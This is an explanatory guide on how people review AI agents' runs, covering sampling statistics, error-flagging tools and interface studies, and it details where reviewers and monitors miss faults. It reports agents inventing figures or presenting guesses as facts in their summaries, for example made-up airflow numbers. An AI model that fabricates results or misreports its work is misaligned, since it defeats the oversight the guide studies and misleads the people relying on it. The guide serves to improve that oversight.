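| Share of summaries that are faulty | Openings needed if the reviewer notices every fault | Openings needed if the reviewer notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

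Reviewers may notice fewer than half of the faults in the traces they open. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, 13.6% of testers caught the dangerous command. A reviewer who noticed faults at that rate would need to open 440 traces instead of 59. The rate could well be higher for checking a summary against its trace, which is a different task from answering a prompt, but opening traces carelessly clearly adds little. Auditors call the risk of missing a fault in an item they examine non-sampling risk, and it remains even if they examine every item.

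A reviewer can open fewer runs when the batch is small, because each sound run they open raises the share of faulty runs among those left. If 10 of 200 runs are faulty, opening 51 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only two are faulty, the reviewer needs to open 155 for the same chance.

A clean result is easy to overrate. If a reviewer checks 59 summaries from a large collection and all of them are sound, that is good evidence against a fault rate of 5% or more. But if the true rate were 2%, the same check would still find no faults 30% of the time. The formula also covers only the chance of finding at least one fault, which is enough to show that a batch has a problem. Finding every faulty run would take far more work.

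### Why steps from one run count for less

The calculation treats each opening as independent evidence, but steps from the same run are not independent. In the aquarium run, the guess in step 5 affects the agent's calculation, the result and the final message. A reviewer who opens ten steps of a run without a guess has therefore learned about only one run.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If a reviewer opens *n* steps in total, with *m* from each run, and *ρ* is how closely steps from one run resemble each other (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the steps are worth about

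*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose *ρ* is 0.5. Sixty steps, ten from each of six runs, are then worth about 11. One step from each of 60 runs is worth the full 60, although the reviewer will spend longer getting oriented in each new run.

Separate runs can also resemble each other if they share a model, a set of instructions or a website. Auditors often divide a population like this into groups of similar items and sample from each group. They draw conclusions only about the groups they sampled. A reviewer could group runs by task in the same way.

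A fault in one run can help the reviewer decide which other runs to open. ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, suggests that auditors who find several errors with a common feature, such as a location or a period, can find and check every item with that feature. Likewise, if an agent guessed a ticket price in one run, the reviewer can search for all runs that visited the same website.

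### ReasonDiag and its false alarms

Choosing which items to review based on risk is easier if software can flag the suspicious ones. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that identifies possible errors in raw reasoning and traces their effects.

They first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models online, asking them to find and explain the errors in an example. Some began with the model's plan, others began with key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. The users found long reasoning hard to follow, and several could not connect conclusions to the statements behind them. Some searched the web to check a claim.

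ReasonDiag automates much of this work:

1. Software splits the reasoning into sentences. GPT-5 labels the role of each one, such as planning or computing, and decides whether it makes a claim that can be checked.
2. For each checkable sentence, GPT-5 lists the earlier sentences on which it depends.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence. If the evidence is missing or conflicting, ReasonDiag flags the sentence.
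4. GPT-5 translates the sentence and its premises into formal logic, and another program tests whether the conclusion follows. Even a small unstated assumption can produce a flag.

The first view shows the steps as a row of circles, with red arcs from each error to the later steps it affects. The second summarizes the reasoning by section, and the third contains the original text. Clicking a flagged step opens the evidence against it or the premises it relied on.

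Chen and colleagues tested the detection on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled. They compared it with GPT-5 using prompts adapted from two existing benchmarks. The figures are averages over the 13 pieces.

| Method | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5 with the BIG-Bench prompt | 66% | 43% |
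| GPT-5 with the DeltaBench prompt | 4% | 5% |

The DeltaBench prompt was built to judge whole sections, so its low scores may not be a fair measure of it. ReasonDiag found more errors than the other prompt but also raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that a missed error can send the reader back through the whole text, while a false alarm takes one check. That is reasonable when the reader has time to check the false alarms, which make up about seven flags in ten.

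Overall, 44% of the false alarms had spread from an earlier one. In one example, the fact-checking program misjudged a statement about sums of consecutive integers, and ReasonDiag then flagged 18 steps in a row. Another burst in the same piece of reasoning covered 98 steps. A reader should therefore check the earliest flag in a burst first and not count each flag as a separate warning.

Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes. One, a mathematics student, started from the wrong answer at the end of 97 steps of reasoning and followed the red path back to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow correctly. Another examined a question about baseball statistics. The model had introduced a figure with "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without new evidence. An agent could come to treat its $30 estimate as a fact in the same way.

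Participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps, but 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread, since crossing lines made some diagrams hard to read. The ratings are good evidence that people liked the tool but weak evidence that they would miss fewer errors with it, because the study had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found. ReasonDiag works best on full reasoning text, which the leading commercial models do not provide. It can run on a summary of the reasoning, with less detail.

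### How well models locate errors in traces

*TRAIL* tests how well models find errors in agents' traces, including tool calls and results. Its 148 traces come from agents that answered research questions or fixed software. Annotators marked 841 errors, and 575 of the 1,987 recorded steps had at least one. A model has to name both the step and the type of each error. In 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces.

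The latest published scores come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 in two ways. The model either read a whole trace at once, or judged each step separately and also answered broader questions about the run, such as whether the agent had kept to its plan.

| GPT-5.4's method | Flags on a faulty step: research | Flags on a faulty step: software | Step and type both correct: research | Step and type both correct: software |
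|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 29% | 7% | 15% | 1% |
| Step by step, with broader questions | 82% | 86% | 62% | 64% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly when they read whole traces. All three models are several months old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the gap between two methods using the same model suggests that a team should not just give a model a long trace and ask what went wrong. About 29% of steps in the benchmark contain an error, so even flagging steps at random would often pick out a faulty one. Some traces were too long for GPT-5.4 to read at once, including 23% of those from software tasks.

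The 82% is the share of flags that landed on a faulty step, so it doesn't measure how many errors the tool missed. A tool that flagged one obvious error per trace and missed all the others would score 100%. The researchers also work for Deepchecks, a company with a commercial interest in such tools. They found that the benchmark's labels were inconsistent. When an agent called a tool incorrectly several times, the annotators sometimes marked the agent's step and sometimes the tool's, so a sensible flag can count as wrong.

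One example shows why the step-by-step method needs the broader questions. An agent had to find airflow figures for two devices in a YouTube video, failed to find them, and invented two numbers. Both methods caught the invention. Only the checks on single steps caught an incorrect tool call, and only the broader questions caught the poor search and the agent's repetition of failed attempts. Reviewers should also open the flagged step rather than rely on the explanation beside the flag, because in this trace the explanation for one low score describes the invented figures as correct.

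Transcript-analysis tools do similar work across many runs. In Docent, from the research lab Transluce, a user describes a behavior in ordinary language, and a model searches the transcripts for it and links to the passages it finds. Docent can also group similar findings. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool, runs "scanners" over a collection of transcripts. A scanner can be a question for a model or a text-pattern search, and users can compare its results with human labels. A search for "the agent estimated a price it could not find" could catch the aquarium run and similar ones, but only if someone thinks to search for that behavior.

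### The parts without a flag

Flags can lead reviewers to neglect everything else, much as code reviewers who started from a machine's comments added few of the faults it had missed. Under the PCAOB's (2024) amendments on technology-assisted analysis, auditors who use software to pick out specific items must also decide whether the remaining items could reasonably contain an error that matters, alone or together with others, and must test them if so. Some commenters asked whether a full analysis that flags nothing is sufficient evidence. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because the answer depends on the circumstances.

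For a reviewer of agents, the remaining risk depends on how many faults the tool misses. Suppose 10 of 200 runs are faulty, and a tool flags whole runs with the same error rates ReasonDiag had on sentences. It would flag about 26 runs, eight of them faulty. The other two faulty runs would be among the 174 it didn't flag.

Opening 24 of those 174 at random gives a 26% chance of finding either one. Random checks are a poor way to catch the last few faults, but they can expose a tool that is failing badly. If the agent had a habit that the tool was not built to notice, and that habit spoiled 19 of the 174 runs, opening 24 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the spoiled runs.

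A random sample, like the one Anthropic's computer-use reviewers read, works best if the interface hides the tool's labels until the reviewer has reached a judgment. Otherwise, the reviewer may take the lack of a flag to mean that there is nothing to find.

### Two hours and 200 runs

A reviewer with two hours can combine all of this in one plan. The only close measurement of how long a check takes comes from Zhao and colleagues' test of AgentGUI, in which eight people answered questions about agents' traces. Each answer took an average of 90 seconds in AgentGUI and 145 seconds in an ordinary dashboard.

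The batch is invented. It has 200 runs, 20 irreversible actions in 20 different runs, and the 26 flagged runs from the previous example.

| Order | What the reviewer opens | Number | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The list of actions and flags, to plan the session | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Every irreversible action, beside the user's request | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | The earliest flagged step in each flagged run | 26 | 39 |
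| 4 | Randomly chosen runs from the 174 without a flag | 24 | 36 |
| 5 | Whatever the earlier checks call for | | 10 |

The reviewer checks irreversible actions first because there may still be time to limit the damage. Software can list these actions from the action log. The runs that contain them stay in the random draw unless they are flagged, because the reviewer has checked only one action in each.

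In each of the random runs, 90 seconds is enough for the reviewer to answer one question. In half of these runs, the reviewer can look for the source of the summary's most important claim. In the other half, software can pick a consequential entry from the log, and the reviewer can check whether the summary mentions it. Both checks will miss some faults. If the reviewer notices half of the faults, 24 checks that find none are good evidence only against a fault rate above about 23%.

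More time would raise the chance of finding a fault, but slowly. If nine of the 174 runs were faulty, even a reviewer who noticed every fault would have to open 49 runs, which takes about 74 minutes, to be 95% sure of finding one.

The plan also depends on how long each check takes. Zhao and colleagues' participants had guidance on where to find the information, and judging whether a payment was right may take longer than looking up a fact. At 145 seconds each, the 70 checks would take 169 minutes, and a reviewer who did them all first would have less than four minutes left for the random runs. It is safer to reserve 36 minutes for the random runs at the start and check fewer flags, beginning with those where an error could do the most harm.

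If a batch has 100 irreversible actions, checking them would take two and a half hours. It is better to have someone approve such actions before the agent takes them. If the agent has already taken them, the reviewer can use value-weighted selection, a method from ISA 530 that gives every dollar the same chance of selection. A $500 payment is ten times as likely to be selected as a $50 one. This works for payments but not for deleted files, which have no obvious dollar value.

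The last ten minutes are for following up a fault, for example by searching the other runs for the same website or the same kind of guess. That is not enough time if the random checks find several faults. Three faulty runs out of 24 would suggest that about 22 of the 174 unflagged runs are faulty. Correcting only those three would leave most of the faulty runs uncorrected, so the reviewer should hold back the whole batch until someone finds what the faulty runs have in common.

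## Testing whether the interface improves decisions

The two-hour plan assumed that a reviewer notices half of the faults in the runs they open. A team can measure the real share only by giving reviewers outputs it already knows to be right or wrong and recording their decisions. The same kind of test can show whether reviewers make better decisions with an interface that has several levels of detail than with a plain log.

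### What to measure

A test should separately record the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs they reject. A single accuracy figure combines the two and can be misleading. If 5 of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who catches four of the five but also rejects ten correct outputs is right only 89% of the time, yet is far more useful if a wrong output does real damage.

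Time matters because a review that takes longer than the task defeats the purpose of using an agent. Confidence matters most when the reviewer is mistaken, since someone who accepts a wrong answer with doubts may look again or ask a colleague. One common measure of confidence is the Brier score. If *c* is a person's stated confidence in a decision, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 when the decision is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score over *n* decisions is

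*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better. Someone who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 without knowing anything.

Researchers often also measure how well people understand the agent's reasoning and which display they prefer. These measures are easier to collect, but they can't replace the four above.

### The controlled study of Magentic-UI

After comparing three summary designs, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one interface from the best parts and tested it on 12 new participants, again employees of a large technology firm. Each participant judged eight finished runs by an agent that used GPT-5, four in the ordinary Magentic-UI display and four in the new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with displays, which they had not done in the earlier comparison.

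The new interface kept the whole trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement. Clicking an icon scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the evidence. Participants could also open the original website and browse freely. They had about five minutes per run, then said whether the result was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

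| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per run | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

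The study does not list the counts in the second and third rows, but they follow from its published averages. By these counts, the new interface did not help participants catch any more wrong answers, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected in the ordinary display. However, participants caught wrong answers about 15% faster with the new interface.

The most worrying result is that people using the new interface were as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident, so low confidence was a useful warning of a mistake.

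The check marks may be part of the reason. As in the earlier comparison, the list repeated any false claim in the trace, but here it put a green check mark next to the claim. One participant accepted results because the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all "make sense to me". Many participants checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

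Two features of the study make it hard to predict how well a real product would work. The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, while a product would need a model to write them, and the model would make mistakes. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which could have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so reviewers at work might catch fewer than 13 in 24 with either display.

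### What the effect sizes mean

The study reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. Confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose by 1.2 points and individual ratings typically varied by about 1.3, which gives a *g* of 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The 95% interval around that 0.85 runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which corresponds to an increase of between almost zero and about 2.5 points on the confidence scale. The comparison used only 11 acceptances from each display. The calculation also treats them as independent, although one person could supply two of them, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

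For accuracy, *g* was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The study was too small to show whether the interface made judgment moderately worse or much better. For the time taken to catch wrong answers, *g* was −0.65, which suggests a saving, but the interval also included a slight slowdown. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the study had little statistical power.

### How many judgments a test needs

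Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates with two displays. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about this many independent judgments per display:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With the study's rates of 35 in 48 and 37 in 48, *n* is about 1,700, or 35 times the 48 judgments it had. The number rises further because judgments by the same person tend to be similar. If each person judged four outputs in one display, and those four judgments had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the test would need about 2,200 judgments from 550 people per display. Having everyone use both displays can reduce these numbers, because it removes differences between people from the comparison.

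The difference between the two rates is squared in the formula, so detecting a large improvement takes a much smaller sample. The next table starts from the 54% of wrong answers that participants caught in the controlled study. Its counts include only wrong outputs.

| Share caught with the new display | Wrong outputs needed per display |
|---|---|
| 59% | 1,540 |
| 64% | 376 |
| 74% | 87 |

A team with 20 reviewers can therefore tell whether an interface helps a lot, but is unlikely to detect a gain of a few percentage points. Detecting large gains is enough for most teams, because a few points would rarely justify rebuilding the interface.

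### ReTrace's readers understood more

Felder and colleagues tested ReTrace, the tool that groups raw reasoning into phases, with 18 people from a university. Each person read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on three problems, once as plain text, once as boxes and once as a timeline. The problems were an arithmetic question about selling hair clips, a reading question about a medieval war and a logic puzzle about four houses.

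People described the model's strategy better with ReTrace than with plain text. Two researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 2 without knowing which display each person had used. The median was 1.5 with either version and 1 with plain text. The boxes also lowered the median workload score from 20.5 to 12.5. One participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters". All but one of the participants preferred ReTrace, although it saved no measurable time.

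Other results were less clear. Participants' typical error in estimating how much of the reasoning was checking fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but ReTrace displayed that share on the screen. When participants had to find the step where the model became confident, 13 of 18 succeeded with the boxes, 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline.

The study can't show whether ReTrace helps people catch mistakes. Participants correctly judged the model's answer in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that no display could have done much better than plain text. A reader can also understand how a model reached an answer without noticing that one of its premises is false.

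### Displays that people like

Several recent experiments measured both preference and judgment, and the two often diverged. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, cite some of these experiments to argue for testing readability, preference, correctness and trust separately.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with 559 participants. They solved ten law-school admission questions with help from a model that answered half of them correctly. Participants who saw only the model's answer got 6.18 right on average, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11. The summary raised trust in the model from 3.61 to 3.83 out of 5 without improving participants' answers. Both groups believed they had got about eight right. Their Brier scores were 0.289 and 0.296, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50%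 confidence every time.

A third group saw the full reasoning and got only 5.46 right. That result is harder to interpret because the reasoning they saw came from a different, smaller model, and they had to press a button to see the model's answer.

People can also prefer a format that is worse for checking. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented reasoning in six formats to 50 people and planted errors in some of it. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also flagged sound reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred.

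The best format can depend on the task. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people a model's reasoning either as text or as a diagram with the same content. On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw the diagram followed wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often than those who read the text, but they found the diagram less satisfying and more work. On visual pattern puzzles, people liked the diagram better, but those who saw it corrected a smaller share of the AI's wrong answers, by 23 percentage points. A team that chose the format by user satisfaction would have picked the less effective one for both kinds of puzzle.

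Other studies found no significant difference in judgment. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 37 people who read reasoning rewritten for users found it easier and more useful than did 43 people who read standard reasoning, but they were not significantly better at judging answers or correcting mistakes. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that presentation format had no significant effect on fact-checking tasks, where users responded more to whether the reasoning was reliable.

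These experiments mostly used short puzzles, and people could inspect the model's argument. Someone reviewing an agent can often open the page or file behind a claim, which is better evidence than an argument. But that evidence helps only if the reviewer opens it, and a display that makes reviewers feel sure gives them less reason to do so.

### A test with planted errors

A team can avoid most of these problems by planting errors in its own agents' runs. The procedure below combines methods from the studies above, though no one has tested it as a whole.

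1. **Plant one error per run.** Start with runs that a person has confirmed to be correct, change one thing, and carry the change through every later step. If the adult ticket price changes, so must the calculation and the final answer. Lim and colleagues verified by hand that each altered text contained exactly one intended error. Add some runs with natural errors, because planted ones may be easier to spot.
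2. **Vary the depth.** Note the highest level at which a reviewer could detect each error, as in the examples after this list. The results then show whether reviewers miss what is on the first screen or fail to open what lies below it. A log of opened items helps to tell the two apart.
3. **Include a raw-trace control.** Show the same runs to some reviewers as a plain, searchable log, and to others as a summary that does not open. The plain log shows whether the levels help at all, and the closed summary shows whether drill-down adds anything. Rotate the runs so that each appears in every display. The summaries should come from the model that will write them in the product.
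4. **Ask where the error is.** A reviewer who rejects an output for the wrong reason has not caught the error. Lim and colleagues asked people to mark the faulty step and then choose the type of error from five options, only two of which were ever correct.
5. **Use the time people really have.** If reviewers at work spend 90 seconds on a run, a test that allows five minutes will make them look too good.
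6. **Use a realistic fault rate as well as a high one.** Someone who knows that half of the outputs are wrong will search harder than someone who has just approved 30 good ones. But at a 5% fault rate, a test needs 1,740 reviews per display to include 87 wrong outputs, which takes 116 hours at four minutes each. It is cheaper to compare displays at a high fault rate and then run a shorter test at the real one. In 400 reviews there would be only 20 wrong outputs, enough to expose a collapse in attention but not a modest decline.
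7. **Repeat the test over several weeks.** Participants in the controlled study found the new interface hard to learn, so a first session may understate its value. Attention can also fade with repetition, as the permission-prompt experiment suggested.
8. **Set the standard for success beforehand.** For example, the team could require the interface to catch 20 percentage points more of the wrong outputs, with no more right outputs rejected and no rise in confidence when reviewers are mistaken.

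For the aquarium run, the planted errors could look like this:

| Highest level where the error is detectable | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Summary | The savings are for three visits, but the family asked about four |
| Step list | A step mentions that the youth price is an estimate, but the summary does not |
| Original record | The summary and step list give the membership price as $249, but the saved page has $259 |

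Reviewers should know that the session is a test or that their work may include planted errors, even if they do not know where. Planted errors must never reach a customer or trigger a real action.

### Asking for a judgment first

If reviewers accept too many wrong outputs in the test, a team can try to slow them down. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they rely on an AI. In a common version, people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

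There is little evidence on whether asking people to form their own view first helps when an interface displays a model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked all their participants for an answer before showing the reasoning, so they had no comparison group for measuring the effect of asking. Fernandes and colleagues hid the answer behind a button to make people form their own view, but the group with the button did worst. That group had already read the model's argument before reaching the button, and the comparison is unreliable anyway because the model was different. The researchers still recommend asking people to reason for themselves before they see either the reasoning or the answer.

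Measures that make people more cautious can also make them reject good outputs. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which several such measures reduced overreliance but did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

Before seeing any of a long trace, a reviewer can write down what a correct result would need, even though they can't judge the result yet. The family could list an adult price, a price for each child and a membership price, and roughly guess the savings. If the summary then leaves out the youth price, they can see that an item on their list is missing. Making the list adds about a minute to every run, including the good ones, so it makes most sense when a wrong result would have serious consequences.

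### Arguments for and against

Another remedy is to show the reviewer an argument against the answer alongside the argument for it. Palod and colleagues tested this with five groups of 25 people, who judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Half the answers were wrong. The participants knew some science but could rarely solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
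|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw both sides of the argument accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw raw reasoning. Palod and colleagues describe raw reasoning as persuasive without being informative. That seems too harsh, because raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The description fits one-sided arguments better, since participants rated them helpful most often, in 83% of cases, and accepted the most wrong answers after seeing them.

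Whether the two-sided version is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong. If these rates held for 1,000 outputs of which 100 were wrong, showing arguments for and against instead of raw reasoning would prevent about 7 wrong acceptances but cause about 66 more rejections of good work. That is a good trade only if accepting a wrong output does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The two-sided version could suit the review of a large payment, but would be a nuisance when reviewing a list of recipes.

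The benefit may also depend on what the reviewer knows. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given time, 64% of judgments were correct with both sides of the argument and 52% with a summary. Among those who said they already knew the answer, 62% were correct with both sides and 79% with the summary. People sorted themselves into these groups, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test a remedy on the people who will use it.

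Some changes add no time to the review. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that their prominent green check marks contributed to false confidence. A designer could instead label met requirements "reported by the agent" in plain text and use color only for those that are unknown or contradicted. Nobody has measured whether this helps, but a team with a set of planted errors could run the same test with and without the check marks to find out.
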